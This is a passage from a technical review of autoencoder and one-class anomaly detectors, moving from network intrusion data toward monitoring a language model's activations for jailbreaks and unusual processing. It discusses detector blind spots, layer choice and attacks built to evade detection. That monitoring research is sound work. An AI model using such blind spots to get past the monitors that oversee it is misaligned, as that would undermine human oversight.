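The reasoning is that an attack which resembles normal traffic may have a short latent vector and a small reconstruction error after the first pass. Its reconstruction should still be slightly off, and a second pass could magnify the flaw and push z₂ away from the origin. However, the second pass receives only x̂₁, which the decoder computed from z₁ alone, so an attack and a normal record with the same z₁ also have the same z₂. The second pass can therefore enlarge only the differences that the first encoding preserved. Any further gain has to come from the extra loss terms, which may lead training to a better encoder.

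The double-shrink model raised the AUROC on remote-to-local attacks, where its designers sought an improvement, from 0.924 to 0.936, with a spread of about 0.01 for each model over the ten runs. On the other three groups the two models differed by at most 0.004. The overall AUROC is the average over the four groups, weighted by their size. Remote-to-local attacks are 22% of the attacks in the test set, so a gain of 0.012 on them should raise the overall score by about 0.003, which matches the observed rise from 0.960 to 0.963. On the remaining five datasets, the double-shrink model did slightly better on two and slightly worse on three, so it showed no general improvement.

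Bui and colleagues also set a threshold that accepted 90% of the normal training data. At that threshold, the shrink autoencoder caught 1,892 of the 2,887 remote-to-local attacks and the double-shrink autoencoder caught 2,011. Both raised about 1,000 false alarms on some 9,700 normal records. A detector with an AUROC above 0.93 can therefore still miss three in ten of these attacks, even at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

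The double-shrink network uses sigmoid units in its bottleneck, which does not fit well with the earlier argument about tanh. Sigmoid outputs range from 0 to 1, so zero is at a flat end of the curve, where normal data should not be according to that argument. The model still performs well, so the steepness of the units around the origin is probably not essential to the method.

### Moving the centre, or adding labelled attacks

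*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a variant that penalises distance from a centre learned together with the model's weights, instead of distance from the origin. A learned centre can cause collapse in Deep SVDD, but here the reconstruction term discourages it. According to the same paper, an autoencoder will learn to treat attacks as normal if enough of them are hidden in its training data. Moving the centre doesn't prevent this. *A clustering-based shrink autoencoder for detecting anomalies in intrusion detection systems* (Bui, Cao and colleagues, 2019) adds clustering to handle traffic that doesn't form a single group.

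Cao's later work abandons the one-class setting. *aDisRAE* (Nguyen, Dang and Cao, 2025) starts from a model trained on both normal data and labelled attacks. The model's penalty is the latent length |z| for a normal record and 1/|z| for an attack, so training pulls normal records towards the origin and pushes attacks away from it. Attacks that closely imitate normal traffic still tend to end up near the normal cluster.

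Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to push hardest on the attacks that look most normal. Before training, they give each attack an outlier score r between 0 and 1, based on either its distance to the nearest of 2,000 randomly chosen normal records or the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder. The penalty for an attack becomes (1 − r)/|z|, so an attack with r = 0.1 is pushed nine times as hard as one with r = 0.9 at the same distance from the origin. They report AUROC gains of up to 10% on three traffic datasets, including NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. The method needs known attacks for training, whereas the shrink autoencoder was designed to work without them.

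## What a penalty on latent length does

On network traffic, the shrink regulariser made latent distance a better anomaly score, but those experiments don't explain how it changes what an encoder learns. Ghafourian, Shui and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted collapse regularized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, tried to work this out for a very similar penalty. For a normal example x, their loss is

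‖x − x̂‖ + β‖z‖.

"Targeted collapse" refers to the second term, which pulls latent vectors towards one chosen point, the origin. The term penalises length rather than its square, so it pulls a latent vector of length 0.1 as strongly as one of length 10. The anomaly score for a new input is the whole sum, whereas Cao and colleagues used either latent distance or reconstruction error.

### What the equations predict

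The theory covers a simplified model with squared lengths, linear layers without biases, and data centred on zero. It also replaces ordinary training steps with gradient flow, the limit in which each step is infinitely small.

Ghafourian and colleagues first leave out the decoder and train an encoder matrix W only to make latent vectors short. If S is the covariance matrix of the data, then

dW/dt = −WS, so W(t) = W(0) U e^(−Λt) Uᵀ.

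The columns of U are the principal directions, perpendicular axes along which the data is uncorrelated, and Λ holds the variance along each. The encoder's weight on a direction therefore decays exponentially at a rate equal to the variance along that direction. If two directions have variances of 4 and 1, their weights fall to 1.8% and 37% of their starting values after one unit of time.

A plain linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the largest variance and discards the rest. Ghafourian and colleagues argue that penalising latent length counteracts this and preserves information about directions in which normal data hardly varies. They trained a linear autoencoder with one latent number on two-dimensional Gaussian data with variances of 4 and 1. Without the penalty, the anomaly score ignored the direction with variance 4. With a well-chosen β, the score's contours came close to the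 shape of the data.

Their second theorem includes the decoder W₂ as well as the encoder W₁:

dW₁/dt = [W₂ᵀ(I − W₂W₁) − βW₁] S

dW₂/dt = (I − W₂W₁) S W₁ᵀ.

The paper does not solve these equations, but their fixed points are easy to find. If the data varies in every direction, the only fixed point is W₁ = W₂ = 0, and it is unstable, so training from almost any starting point never settles. With a single direction, the encoder weight drifts towards zero while the decoder weight grows to compensate, and the model slowly turns into a plain autoencoder with very short latent vectors.

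Ghafourian and colleagues say that the penalty does more than rescale an ordinary bottleneck. In their linear model, this is true only for a limited, though possibly long, time. Once the decoder weight is large, it grows roughly as the fourth root of training time, so each further halving of latent length takes about 16 times as long as the one before.

### Benchmark results

For the image benchmarks, Ghafourian and colleagues followed the one-class design of the Deep SVDD tests and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs, grouped here into 20 broad classes. The table gives mean AUROCs.

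| Dataset | Targeted collapse | Deep SVDD | Best other method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.696 | 0.648 | 0.656 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.932 | not compared | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.676 | not compared | 0.788 |

The methods that did better on the last two datasets use larger networks, altered copies of the training images and extra training tasks. The CIFAR-10 average again covers a wide range of scores, from 0.56 for birds to 0.80 for ships.

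On Arrhythmia, the detector flagged the 15% of patients it scored highest, and its performance was measured by F₁. About 15% of patients were anomalies, so F₁ is roughly the share of anomalies caught. Targeted collapse scored 0.60, and the next best method scored 0.56. The test set has about 90 patients, about 14 of them anomalies, so the gap amounts to less than one extra anomaly caught.

These results also depended on tuning. The researchers chose β, the learning rate and the latent dimension by measuring performance on validation data, which requires labelled anomalies. Their β ranged from 10 to 1,000 across datasets, whereas Cao and colleagues fixed λ at 10 in advance.

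Removing the penalty lowered the average AUROC on MNIST from 0.984 to 0.947, and from 0.973 to 0.829 when the digit 8 was the normal data. But setting β to zero also removes latent length from the anomaly score, so the drop could come from worse training, worse scoring or both. A cleaner test added the penalty to an existing detector that fine-tunes a pretrained image classifier on normal images and synthetic anomalies. Only the training loss changed, and the mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.984 to 0.988.

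### A linear example with two directions

A small example with invented numbers can show which anomalies each score catches. Suppose normal data varies independently along two directions, and the autoencoder handles each one separately with an encoder weight w and a decoder weight v. For a direction with standard deviation s, training minimises

(1 − vw)²s² + λw²s² + μv².

The first term is the mean squared reconstruction error, the second is the shrink penalty, and the third is a penalty on the decoder weight. The targeted collapse loss does not include the decoder weight penalty.

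If μ = 0, training can reduce the shrink penalty towards zero without changing any reconstruction. Dividing w by 10 and multiplying v by 10 makes the penalty 100 times smaller, and this step can be repeated indefinitely. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, describe the same problem in models that penalise the size of latent values. The usual remedies are to fix the length of the decoder's weight vectors or to apply weight decay. Evtimova and LeCun consider it unclear how best to limit the weights of decoders with several layers, so they instead require each latent coordinate to keep a minimum variance. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019), in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, combined a penalty on squared latent length with several kinds of decoder penalty, including weight decay, in a model for generating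 images.

If μ > 0, there is a definite optimum. For a given product p = vw, the two penalties have the smallest sum when they are equal, and that sum is 2ps√(λμ). It remains to minimise (1 − p)²s² + 2ps√(λμ), which gives

vw = 1 − √(λμ)/s,

or zero if s is below √(λμ). The decoder penalty closes the loophole, but the two penalties together now erase any direction in which normal data varies too little. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved a similar result for weight decay on both layers. Their autoencoder scales down the principal directions it keeps and drops those below a threshold.

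Now let λ = 10 and μ = 0.001, so that the threshold is 0.1. Let the two directions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The first direction has vw = 0.9, with w ≈ 0.095 and v ≈ 9.5. The second direction's standard deviation is below the threshold, so both its weights are zero.

| Input | Latent length | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data (root mean square length, mean error) | 0.095 | 0.0125 |
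| Anomaly at (4, 0) | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Anomaly at (0, 4) | 0 | 16 |

The anomaly at (4, 0) has four times the usual latent length, but it is also four standard deviations out in the input, so the penalty hasn't made it stand out any more. The anomaly at (0, 4) is 80 standard deviations from the mean, yet it maps exactly to the origin, so latent distance misses it. Reconstruction error detects this anomaly, but no score computed from the latent vector can, because the encoder has discarded what distinguishes it from normal inputs.

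Reconstruction error also picks up (4, 0) here, at 13 times the normal average, but only because the penalties leave a tenth of the first direction unreconstructed. If the data had another 1,000 directions with a standard deviation of 0.05, all of them dropped, the reconstruction errors of normal examples would average about 2.5 and vary by about 0.11. The extra 0.15 from (4, 0) would then hardly show, while latent length would be unaffected. The two scores can therefore catch different anomalies in high dimensions, which is a reason to combine them.

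In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) found real cases like (4, 0). Their autoencoders, each trained on a single MNIST digit, reconstructed some other digits better than many normal test images. They proposed adding the Mahalanobis distance in latent space to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out normal images. With the digit 2 as normal data and 32 latent numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.932.

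For each digit, they also compared the two scores at the bottleneck size where reconstruction error worked best. The combined score did better on eight of the ten digits, but on the digit 5, with only two latent dimensions, it reached 0.802, compared with 0.920 for reconstruction error. These networks had at most a very weak penalty on the bottleneck layer, so changing the score alone can produce gains as large as those Ghafourian and colleagues saw on MNIST.

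### What nonlinear networks may change

A real encoder may not ignore (0, 4) completely. According to the first theorem, the weight on a direction with a standard deviation of 0.05 decays 1/400 as fast as the weight on one with a standard deviation of 1. If training stops early, the encoder may therefore keep some of its random initial weight on the quiet direction and react to an anomaly there by luck. A nonlinear encoder can also ignore a direction near the data but respond to it farther away. The loss constrains its output only on normal examples, so it might map an input like (0, 4) far from the origin or right onto it.

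Nonlinearity doesn't make reconstruction error reliable either. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from all its training data, provided they lie in the plane of the directions it keeps. ReLU networks can behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network acts as a linear map and may extend its accurate reconstructions outwards. Sigmoid units reduce this problem because they flatten out at large inputs, but networks that use them can still reconstruct points between two clusters too well.

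Bouman and Heskes also found such failures in a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space. After training it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they decoded a latent point outside the normal region and got an image that resembled none of the three. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for the training images. Checking latent distance could have caught this failure. But after training on the digits 0 and 1, they found an image that mixed the two digits and had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images. Its latent point lay where the two classes meet, so measuring distance from a common centre might have missed it too. The failures didn't appear in every run, and someone with only normal data can't be sure whether a given network has them.

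### Compressing angles instead of length

Some detectors rely on latent length alone. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a control system that encodes beam profiles with a variational autoencoder and uses Mahalanobis distance to help decide when to switch control methods. The reference distribution is a standard Gaussian, so the squared distance equals the squared latent length. This score rises as the system's magnets drift, but it would not detect a change that does not affect the encoder's output.

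That system has only three latent dimensions. In high dimensions, scoring by latent length can also miss anomalies whose latent vectors are unusually short. Vectors drawn from a 256-dimensional standard Gaussian nearly all have lengths close to 16, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A vector at the origin would therefore be extremely unusual, yet it would get the lowest possible anomaly score.

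Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, therefore keep the length fixed and compress the directions of the latent vectors. They describe each n-dimensional vector by its length r and n − 1 angles. The cosine of the k-th angle is

cos φₖ = zₖ / √(zₖ² + zₖ₊₁² + … + zₙ²).

The method replaces the usual Gaussian penalty with terms that push the average and spread of these cosines in each training batch towards chosen targets. Other terms pull the latent length towards √n. Normal data then gathers in a small patch on the surface of a sphere. The anomaly score is a nearest-neighbour distance like the one Baptiste and colleagues used, with k = 3.

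Ascarate and colleagues argue that this removes empty space much faster than shrinking the radius does. For small angles, reducing every angle by a fraction t multiplies the volume by (1 − t)^(n(n−1)/2), whereas reducing the radius by t multiplies it by (1 − t)^(n−1). In 20 dimensions, a 1% reduction in the angles leaves 15% of the volume, while a 1% reduction in the radius leaves 83%. But the anomaly score depends on distances, and reducing small angles by 1% shortens distances by little more than 1%. The volume argument is therefore a plausible motive for the method, but it doesn't show that anomalies will stand out more.

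The researchers tested the method on Mars rover images and photographs of galaxies. The anomalies in the rover images included meteorites and drill holes, and the anomalous galaxies were those that at least 90% of volunteers had called odd. The researchers decided against testing with a single CIFAR-10 class as the normal data, partly because they consider 5,000 images too few to train on. Every method in the table uses a nearest-neighbour score. "Missed" is the share of anomalies that are not detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

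| Representation | Mars AUROC | Mars missed | Galaxy AUROC | Galaxy missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.669 | 63% | 0.740 | 80% |
| Autoencoder | 0.681 | 64% | 0.754 | 72% |
| Standard variational autoencoder | 0.664 | 66% | 0.741 | 77% |
| One angle compressed | 0.712 | 63% | 0.773 | 82% |
| All angles compressed | 0.764 | 62% | 0.789 | 80% |

Compressing all the angles gave the best AUROC on both datasets, beating the standard variational autoencoder by 0.100 on Mars and 0.048 on the galaxies. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, though, the improvement on Mars was small, and on the galaxies a plain autoencoder missed fewer anomalies. The coordinate conversion also made training about 32% slower with 200 latent dimensions.

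The gain at a low false-alarm rate was much larger when the normal images had class labels, which let the researchers give each class its own direction on the sphere. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, their method missed 23% of anomalies when they compressed all the angles and 61% when they compressed only one. The best competing method in their comparison missed 50%, although its AUROC was about the same (0.898 against 0.895).

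## When normal data falls into several groups

The detectors described so far mostly treat normal data as one group with one centre. This assumption suits image benchmarks, where each detector is usually trained on a single class, such as birds or the digit 8. It can fail badly when normal data forms two groups, as in the earlier example with points near −5 and +5.

### Two groups with a gap between them

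Suppose half of the normal examples come from a Gaussian centred at −3 and half from one centred at +3, while anomalies come from a Gaussian centred at 0. All three have a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean of the normal data is 0, so a detector that measures distance from the mean scores an input x as |x|.

The AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly a scores higher than a random normal example b. By symmetry, we can assume b comes from the group at +3. Then a scores higher when a² > b², or equivalently when (a − b)(a + b) > 0. The two factors are independent Gaussians with means of −3 and +3 and a standard deviation of √2, so each has a 1.7% chance of having the opposite sign to its mean. The product is positive only if exactly one of them does, so the AUROC is 2 × 0.017 × 0.983, or about 0.03.

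Researchers call a score inverted when its AUROC is below 0.5. Reversing this score would raise its AUROC to 0.97, but the reversed score would rate an input at 10 as extremely normal, while the original easily catches it. Someone who doesn't know where the anomalies will be can't tell which direction to use.

A score that allows for two groups avoids the problem. Distance to the nearer group centre gives an AUROC of about 0.93. Under a mixture model, which fits one Gaussian to each group and adds them, normal data is about 45 times as dense at −3 and +3 as at 0. A nearest-neighbour score has the same advantage and doesn't require specifying the number of groups. Out of 1,000 normal examples, about 40 lie within 0.1 of +3 but only about one lies within 0.1 of 0, so an anomaly at 0 is usually farther from its neighbours than a point at +3 is.

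Shrinking the latent vectors doesn't solve the problem. If the encoder is linear, latent length is proportional to |x|, and the AUROC stays at 0.03 however strong the penalty is. A more useful encoder would fold the line at 0 by mapping x to |x| − 3. Both normal groups would then lie around the origin, and an anomaly at 0 would land at −3. But with only this one latent number, the decoder would receive the same value for inputs of −3 and +3. Its best output for both would be 0, which would raise the mean squared error to 10, the full variance of the data. The reconstruction term in the shrink autoencoder therefore penalises the encoding that would make latent distance useful here. Deep SVDD has no decoder and could fold the line, although ignoring x would lower its loss even further.

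### When anomalies overlap with normal data

A better score is enough in the two-group example, but not when the anomalies lie where normal data is densest. Suppose the normal data is a single group centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the anomalies have the same centre but a standard deviation of 1. Distance from the centre then has an AUROC of about 0.30. A score based on the exact density of the normal data has the same AUROC, because the density falls steadily with distance. If the anomalies had a standard deviation of 4, the AUROC would be about 0.70. The normal data is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether anomalies tend to be closer to the centre than normal points or farther from it.

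Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, looked for this effect in image benchmarks. They studied a common class-split protocol, in which a researcher holds out one of a dataset's K classes as the anomaly and trains the detector on the other K − 1 without their labels. Repeating this for each class gives K AUROCs. With ten classes, the normal data is always a mixture of nine.

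Their measure of overlap is neighbourhood class leakage. For an image i with class label yᵢ, it is the share of its k nearest neighbours that belong to another class:

ℓₖ(i) = (1/k) × (number of neighbours j with yⱼ ≠ yᵢ).

If seven of the ten nearest neighbours of a cat picture are not cats, its leakage is 0.7. The leakage of a dataset is the average over all its images. Ten equally large classes mixed at random would have a leakage of about 0.9. In the earlier two-group example, with the anomalies as a third group of equal size, leakage is only about 0.13. Leakage therefore does not detect an inversion caused by measuring distance to the wrong centre.

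Ascárate and colleagues ran the protocol on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. They scored both raw pixels and latent vectors from a variational autoencoder trained on the normal classes. Their three scores were nearest-neighbour distance, the local outlier factor and isolation forest, which counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. None assumes a single centre, and they used the same settings for every held-out class. The table gives averages over the three scores. "Inverted" is the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5, and "near chance" is the share with an AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5.

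| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Inverted | Near chance | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Latent | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | Latent | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

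Direction instability is the share of classes whose AUROC is not clearly on the better side of 0.5. The better side is the one with more classes clearly on it. On Imagenette, only 37% of classes are clearly on the better side. On CIFAR-10's latent vectors, almost no class has an AUROC near 0.5, but about half of the held-out classes score as clearly more anomalous than the normal data and the other half as clearly less.

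The variance of the AUROCs would have been a poor warning sign. It was higher on both versions of Fashion-MNIST than on any version of the other two datasets, but most of the variation there was above 0.5.

Leakage separates Fashion-MNIST from the two harder datasets, but three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. Within Fashion-MNIST, latent vectors had slightly lower leakage than pixels but many more inversions. Computing leakage also requires labelled anomalies, so an operator can't use it to predict whether unknown anomalies will overlap with normal data, though a researcher can use it to check a benchmark.

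Ascárate and colleagues argue that even if a stronger detector put the scores the right way round, this wouldn't show that it can detect anomalies in general, because a method may reach a good AUROC on a known held-out class by exploiting quirks of that split. This is convincing for a fixed representation, but overlap depends on the representation, and they tested only pixels and an autoencoder trained from scratch. Features from a large pretrained network separate these classes much better, so leakage would probably be far lower with them.

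The earlier tests of Deep SVDD and targeted collapse used the reverse split, with one normal class and nine anomalous ones, which Ascárate and colleagues didn't test. Good results on that split are weak evidence that a method can handle normal data from several classes. Overlap between classes may partly explain some of the weak results, such as Deep SVDD's score of 0.51 with birds as normal data. In CIFAR-10's pixel space, about three-quarters of an image's nearest neighbours belong to other classes. Pooling the nine anomalous classes can also hide inversions, because classes with AUROCs above 0.5 offset those below. Computing a separate AUROC for each pair of classes would reveal them.

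### Clustering in the latent space

Ordinary network traffic comes from many services and devices, so it may form several groups. After Bui and colleagues added clustering to the shrink autoencoder in 2019, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering-Based Deep Autoencoders for Network Anomaly Detection*, trained an autoencoder and a clustering algorithm together. The procedure starts from k randomly chosen centres and repeats three steps:

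1. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct normal data while pulling each latent vector towards its nearest centre.
2. Assign each latent vector to the centre that is now nearest.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.

The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest centre. The method often beat the shrink autoencoder on three of four botnet recordings from CTU-13.

The training also pulls the centres towards each other. In a later version of the method, the clustering loss is

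λ₁ (1/n) Σ ‖zᵢ − c(i)‖² + λ₂ (1/k) Σ ‖cⱼ − c₀‖²,

where c(i) is the centre nearest to zᵢ and c₀ is the average of the k centres. The balance between λ₁ and λ₂ matters a great deal. In the two-group example, the variance within each group is 1 and the variance between the group centres is 9, which add up to the total variance of 10. With equally large groups and λ₁ = λ₂, the clustering loss is therefore just a penalty on distance from the overall mean. It favours separate groups over one big one only if λ₁ is larger than λ₂.

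This training doesn't ensure that the autoencoder's features form clear clusters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tried to address this in *A Robust PCA Feature Selection To Assist Deep Clustering Autoencoder-Based Network Anomaly* by first expressing the data along its principal directions. If all the directions are kept, this step only rotates the data and leaves the distances between records unchanged, so it can't create clusters. In a later comparison, the step improved the centroid score on three of eight traffic tasks and lowered it on five.

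In 2023, Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues placed a second autoencoder inside the latent space of the first in *Deep Nested Clustering Auto-Encoder for Anomaly-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. The outer autoencoder clusters the data, and the inner one compresses the result further. On NSL-KDD, this reduces 122 coordinates to 12 and then to 4. The same group extended the tests in 2024 in *Deep Clustering Hierarchical Latent Representation for Anomaly-Based Cyber-Attack Detection*, and the table shows some of the AUROCs they report for the centroid score. CIC-IDS-2017 contains traffic recorded over several days, with different attacks on each day.

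| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | Shrink | Clustering | Nested clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.943 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.794 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.913 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, password guessing | 0.452 | 0.744 | 0.639 | 0.788 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, port scans | 0.276 | 0.769 | 0.755 | 0.812 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, denial of service (Friday) | 0.598 | 0.582 | 0.880 | 0.923 |
| CTU-13, scenario 9 | 0.654 | 0.766 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

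Some of the gain over the shrink autoencoder comes from a weak baseline. The shrink autoencoder had scored higher on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and scenario 9 in earlier experiments by Bui and colleagues. Nested clustering beats those earlier scores by 0.008 to 0.017, although the test sets were not all identical.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from having several groups. The centroid score measures distance from a single centre, so it does not use the clusters at test time. When the 2023 study varied the number of clusters from one to eight, the centroid score and most of the other scores hardly changed. The gain may therefore come more from the extra compression than from the clusters.

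Both studies chose the number of clusters by comparing AUROCs, which requires labelled attacks. The best number was 3 for NSL-KDD, 4 for both the port scans and the denial-of-service attacks, and 8 for UNSW-NB15. Since 8 was the largest number they tried, the best number for UNSW-NB15 may be higher. Clustering requires a modest amount of computation. Each round compares every latent vector with k centres, and overall training time was similar to that of the other models.

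Some scores were unreliable even with clustering. A one-class SVM with a linear kernel, trained on the nested model's latent vectors, scored 0.966 on Friday's denial-of-service attacks but 0.398 on Wednesday's. The local outlier factor stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and the CIC-IDS-2017 tasks, even though it is designed for data with several groups. It used ten neighbours, which may be too few for datasets with tens of thousands of similar records.

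*Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) describes a simpler method that scales every latent vector to the same length and runs the clustering once, after training. It trains on normal examples and anomalies together, so it doesn't need certified normal data, but it assumes that there are far fewer anomalies than members of any normal cluster. A rare but legitimate kind of traffic would break that assumption.

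### Keeping one compact region

Other methods avoid choosing a number of groups by making a single region more compact. The double-shrink autoencoder pulls data more strongly towards the same centre, so it doesn't address the gap between groups. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) criticises Deep SVDD because its sphere can enclose large areas without normal data, and shrinking the radius would exclude many normal examples. Its method instead trains the network to map normal data onto a compact target distribution that leaves little empty space inside its boundary.

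However, a good fit to the target doesn't guarantee good detection. In the two-group example, an increasing function can turn the normal data into a single perfect standard Gaussian. By symmetry, that function maps 0 to 0, so an anomaly at 0 lands in the centre. The function also squeezes the gap between the groups, along with the anomalies in it, into a very narrow region around the centre. Because it preserves the ranking by |x|, the AUROC is still 0.03.

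### One centre for each known group

If the normal examples have class labels, each class can have its own centre. *Multi-Class Deep SVDD* (2023) applies this idea to astronomy, where existing categories of objects fix the number of centres. Training pulls each object towards the centre of its class, and the anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

s(x) = minⱼ ‖φ(x) − cⱼ‖².

Different fixed centres also rule out the simplest kind of collapse, because one constant output can't match all of them. But the network can still reach a very low loss by acting as a classifier that sends each input to one of the known centres. An anomaly that resembles a known class in the features the classifier uses would then get a low anomaly score.

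*Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) also uses class labels, which Deep SVDD ignores. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that extra spheres alone are not enough, since members of one normal class may fall inside the sphere of another. Its method gives each class its own radius and adds constraints that keep the classes apart. It extends the maximum-margin method of Yang and colleagues, which needed labelled anomalies, to work with only normal data, though every normal example must have a class label.

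Labels of this kind are often missing. *Anomaly Detection by Recombining Gated Unsupervised Experts* (2020) combines several expert networks that specialise in different parts of the normal data, and compares three ways of forming the groups. The groups can come from known classes, an attribute already in the data (such as the day network traffic was recorded), or automatic clustering. An attribute takes no extra work to collect but may have little to do with the real groups. For automatic clustering, the number of groups again came from validation scores.

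One can choose the number of groups from normal data alone, at least in a fixed space such as the input features, by fitting mixtures with different numbers of groups and comparing the average log-likelihood of held-out normal examples. In the two-group example, this average is about −2.57 for one Gaussian and −2.11 for two, and a third would add almost nothing. The comparison doesn't work if the encoder is retrained for each number of groups, because an encoder can raise the density of any dataset just by mapping the data closer together. A better fit to normal data may also fail to improve detection, since the anomalies could still lie inside one of the groups.

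### Ordinary use of a language model

A general-purpose language model is hard for all these methods because its ordinary uses span many languages, tasks and formats and have no natural number of groups. A French question about a contract, written as a spreadsheet formula, could be grouped with other French prompts, other legal questions or other formulas. If the operator groups prompts by one of these properties, activations may still vary with the others.

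Training a separate detector for each language or task would make each set of normal data more uniform, but would require much more data overall. If each detector's threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate using 1,000 held-back examples, 50 groups require 50,000 examples in addition to the training data, and someone has to certify them all. Sharing one threshold across all groups requires fewer examples, but is likely to raise too many alarms in loosely packed groups and too few in tight ones.

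Rare legitimate uses are the hardest to handle. Suppose there are 100 unusual kinds of prompt, such as chess problems in Welsh, and each makes up one in 10,000 requests. In a random trusted set of 10,000 prompts, about 37 of these kinds won't appear at all, and most of the others will appear only once or twice. One or two examples are too few to form a cluster or estimate a covariance matrix, so a detector may well give all 100 kinds high anomaly scores.

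Together, they make up 1% of requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, these prompts could therefore account for every false alarm. To cut the rate to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold above the scores of nine in ten of them, and the detector would then miss any anomaly that scored no higher than those prompts.

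## Applying a one-class detector to a language model's activations

No published study appears to have trained a shrink autoencoder on the activations of a large language model. Researchers have tried similar methods, including Deep SVDD, one-class SVMs and ordinary autoencoders, and their results give some idea of what has to change when the data consists of activations instead of network traffic.

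Suppose an operator runs a model with 32 layers and 4,096 residual-stream activations per token at each layer. The operator has 10,000 trusted prompts and wants to flag any other input that the model processes unusually.

### Which activations to record

A connection in NSL-KDD is one record of 122 numbers. A 500-token prompt produces 500 vectors at each of the 32 layers, or about 65 million numbers, so the operator has to choose which ones to keep.

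The simplest choice is to score a single token. The activations at the last token of the prompt can already reflect everything the user wrote, and an alarm there can stop the model before it answers. The activations at the last token of the response can also reflect what the model did, but an alarm there comes after the model has written its answer. Unusual processing in the middle of a long response may barely affect the activations at either token. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score would cover the middle, but long responses would then have more chances to set off a false alarm. Keeping more tokens from each prompt doesn't make up for a small trusted set, because the tokens of one prompt are closely related.

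The choice of layer can matter even more. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors for six language models from activations at the last token of the response. They tested one of these detectors at several layers, using jailbreak attacks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) as anomalies. On Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.799 at layer 24, 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.785 at layer 28. On Gemma 4 26B, it was 0.963 at layer 12 but 0.828 at layer 25, the layer they used in their main experiments. These are single runs with the other settings held fixed, so some of the variation may be noise. Still, an operator without labelled attacks could not have found the best layer.

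One could fit a detector at every layer and flag an input if any detector flags it. If each detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, 32 detectors together flag 28% of normal inputs. In practice, errors are correlated across layers, so the true rate would be lower, but it is safer to take the highest score across layers and set a single threshold on that score.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares each prompt with a fixed bank of harmless prompts and records how the ranking of its nearest neighbours changes from layer to layer. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts then scores the resulting sequence. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it.

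### Rescaling

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1. The large one accounts for 71% of the total variance, so an autoencoder trained on squared error would mainly learn to reconstruct that coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on the trusted prompts removes the imbalance. The divisor also needs a minimum, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation would magnify noise in coordinates that barely vary.

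Activations also differ in size between models, by a factor of up to about 34 among the six that Chen and colleagues studied. Reconstruction error grows with the square of activation size, so the same shrink weight λ could be over a thousand times weaker, relative to the reconstruction term, on one model than on another. Standardising the activations removes this difference, but the error still grows with the number of coordinates. If the typical error per coordinate were the same as on NSL-KDD, moving from 122 coordinates to 4,096 would require raising λ from 10 to about 336 to keep the same balance.

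### Training the encoder

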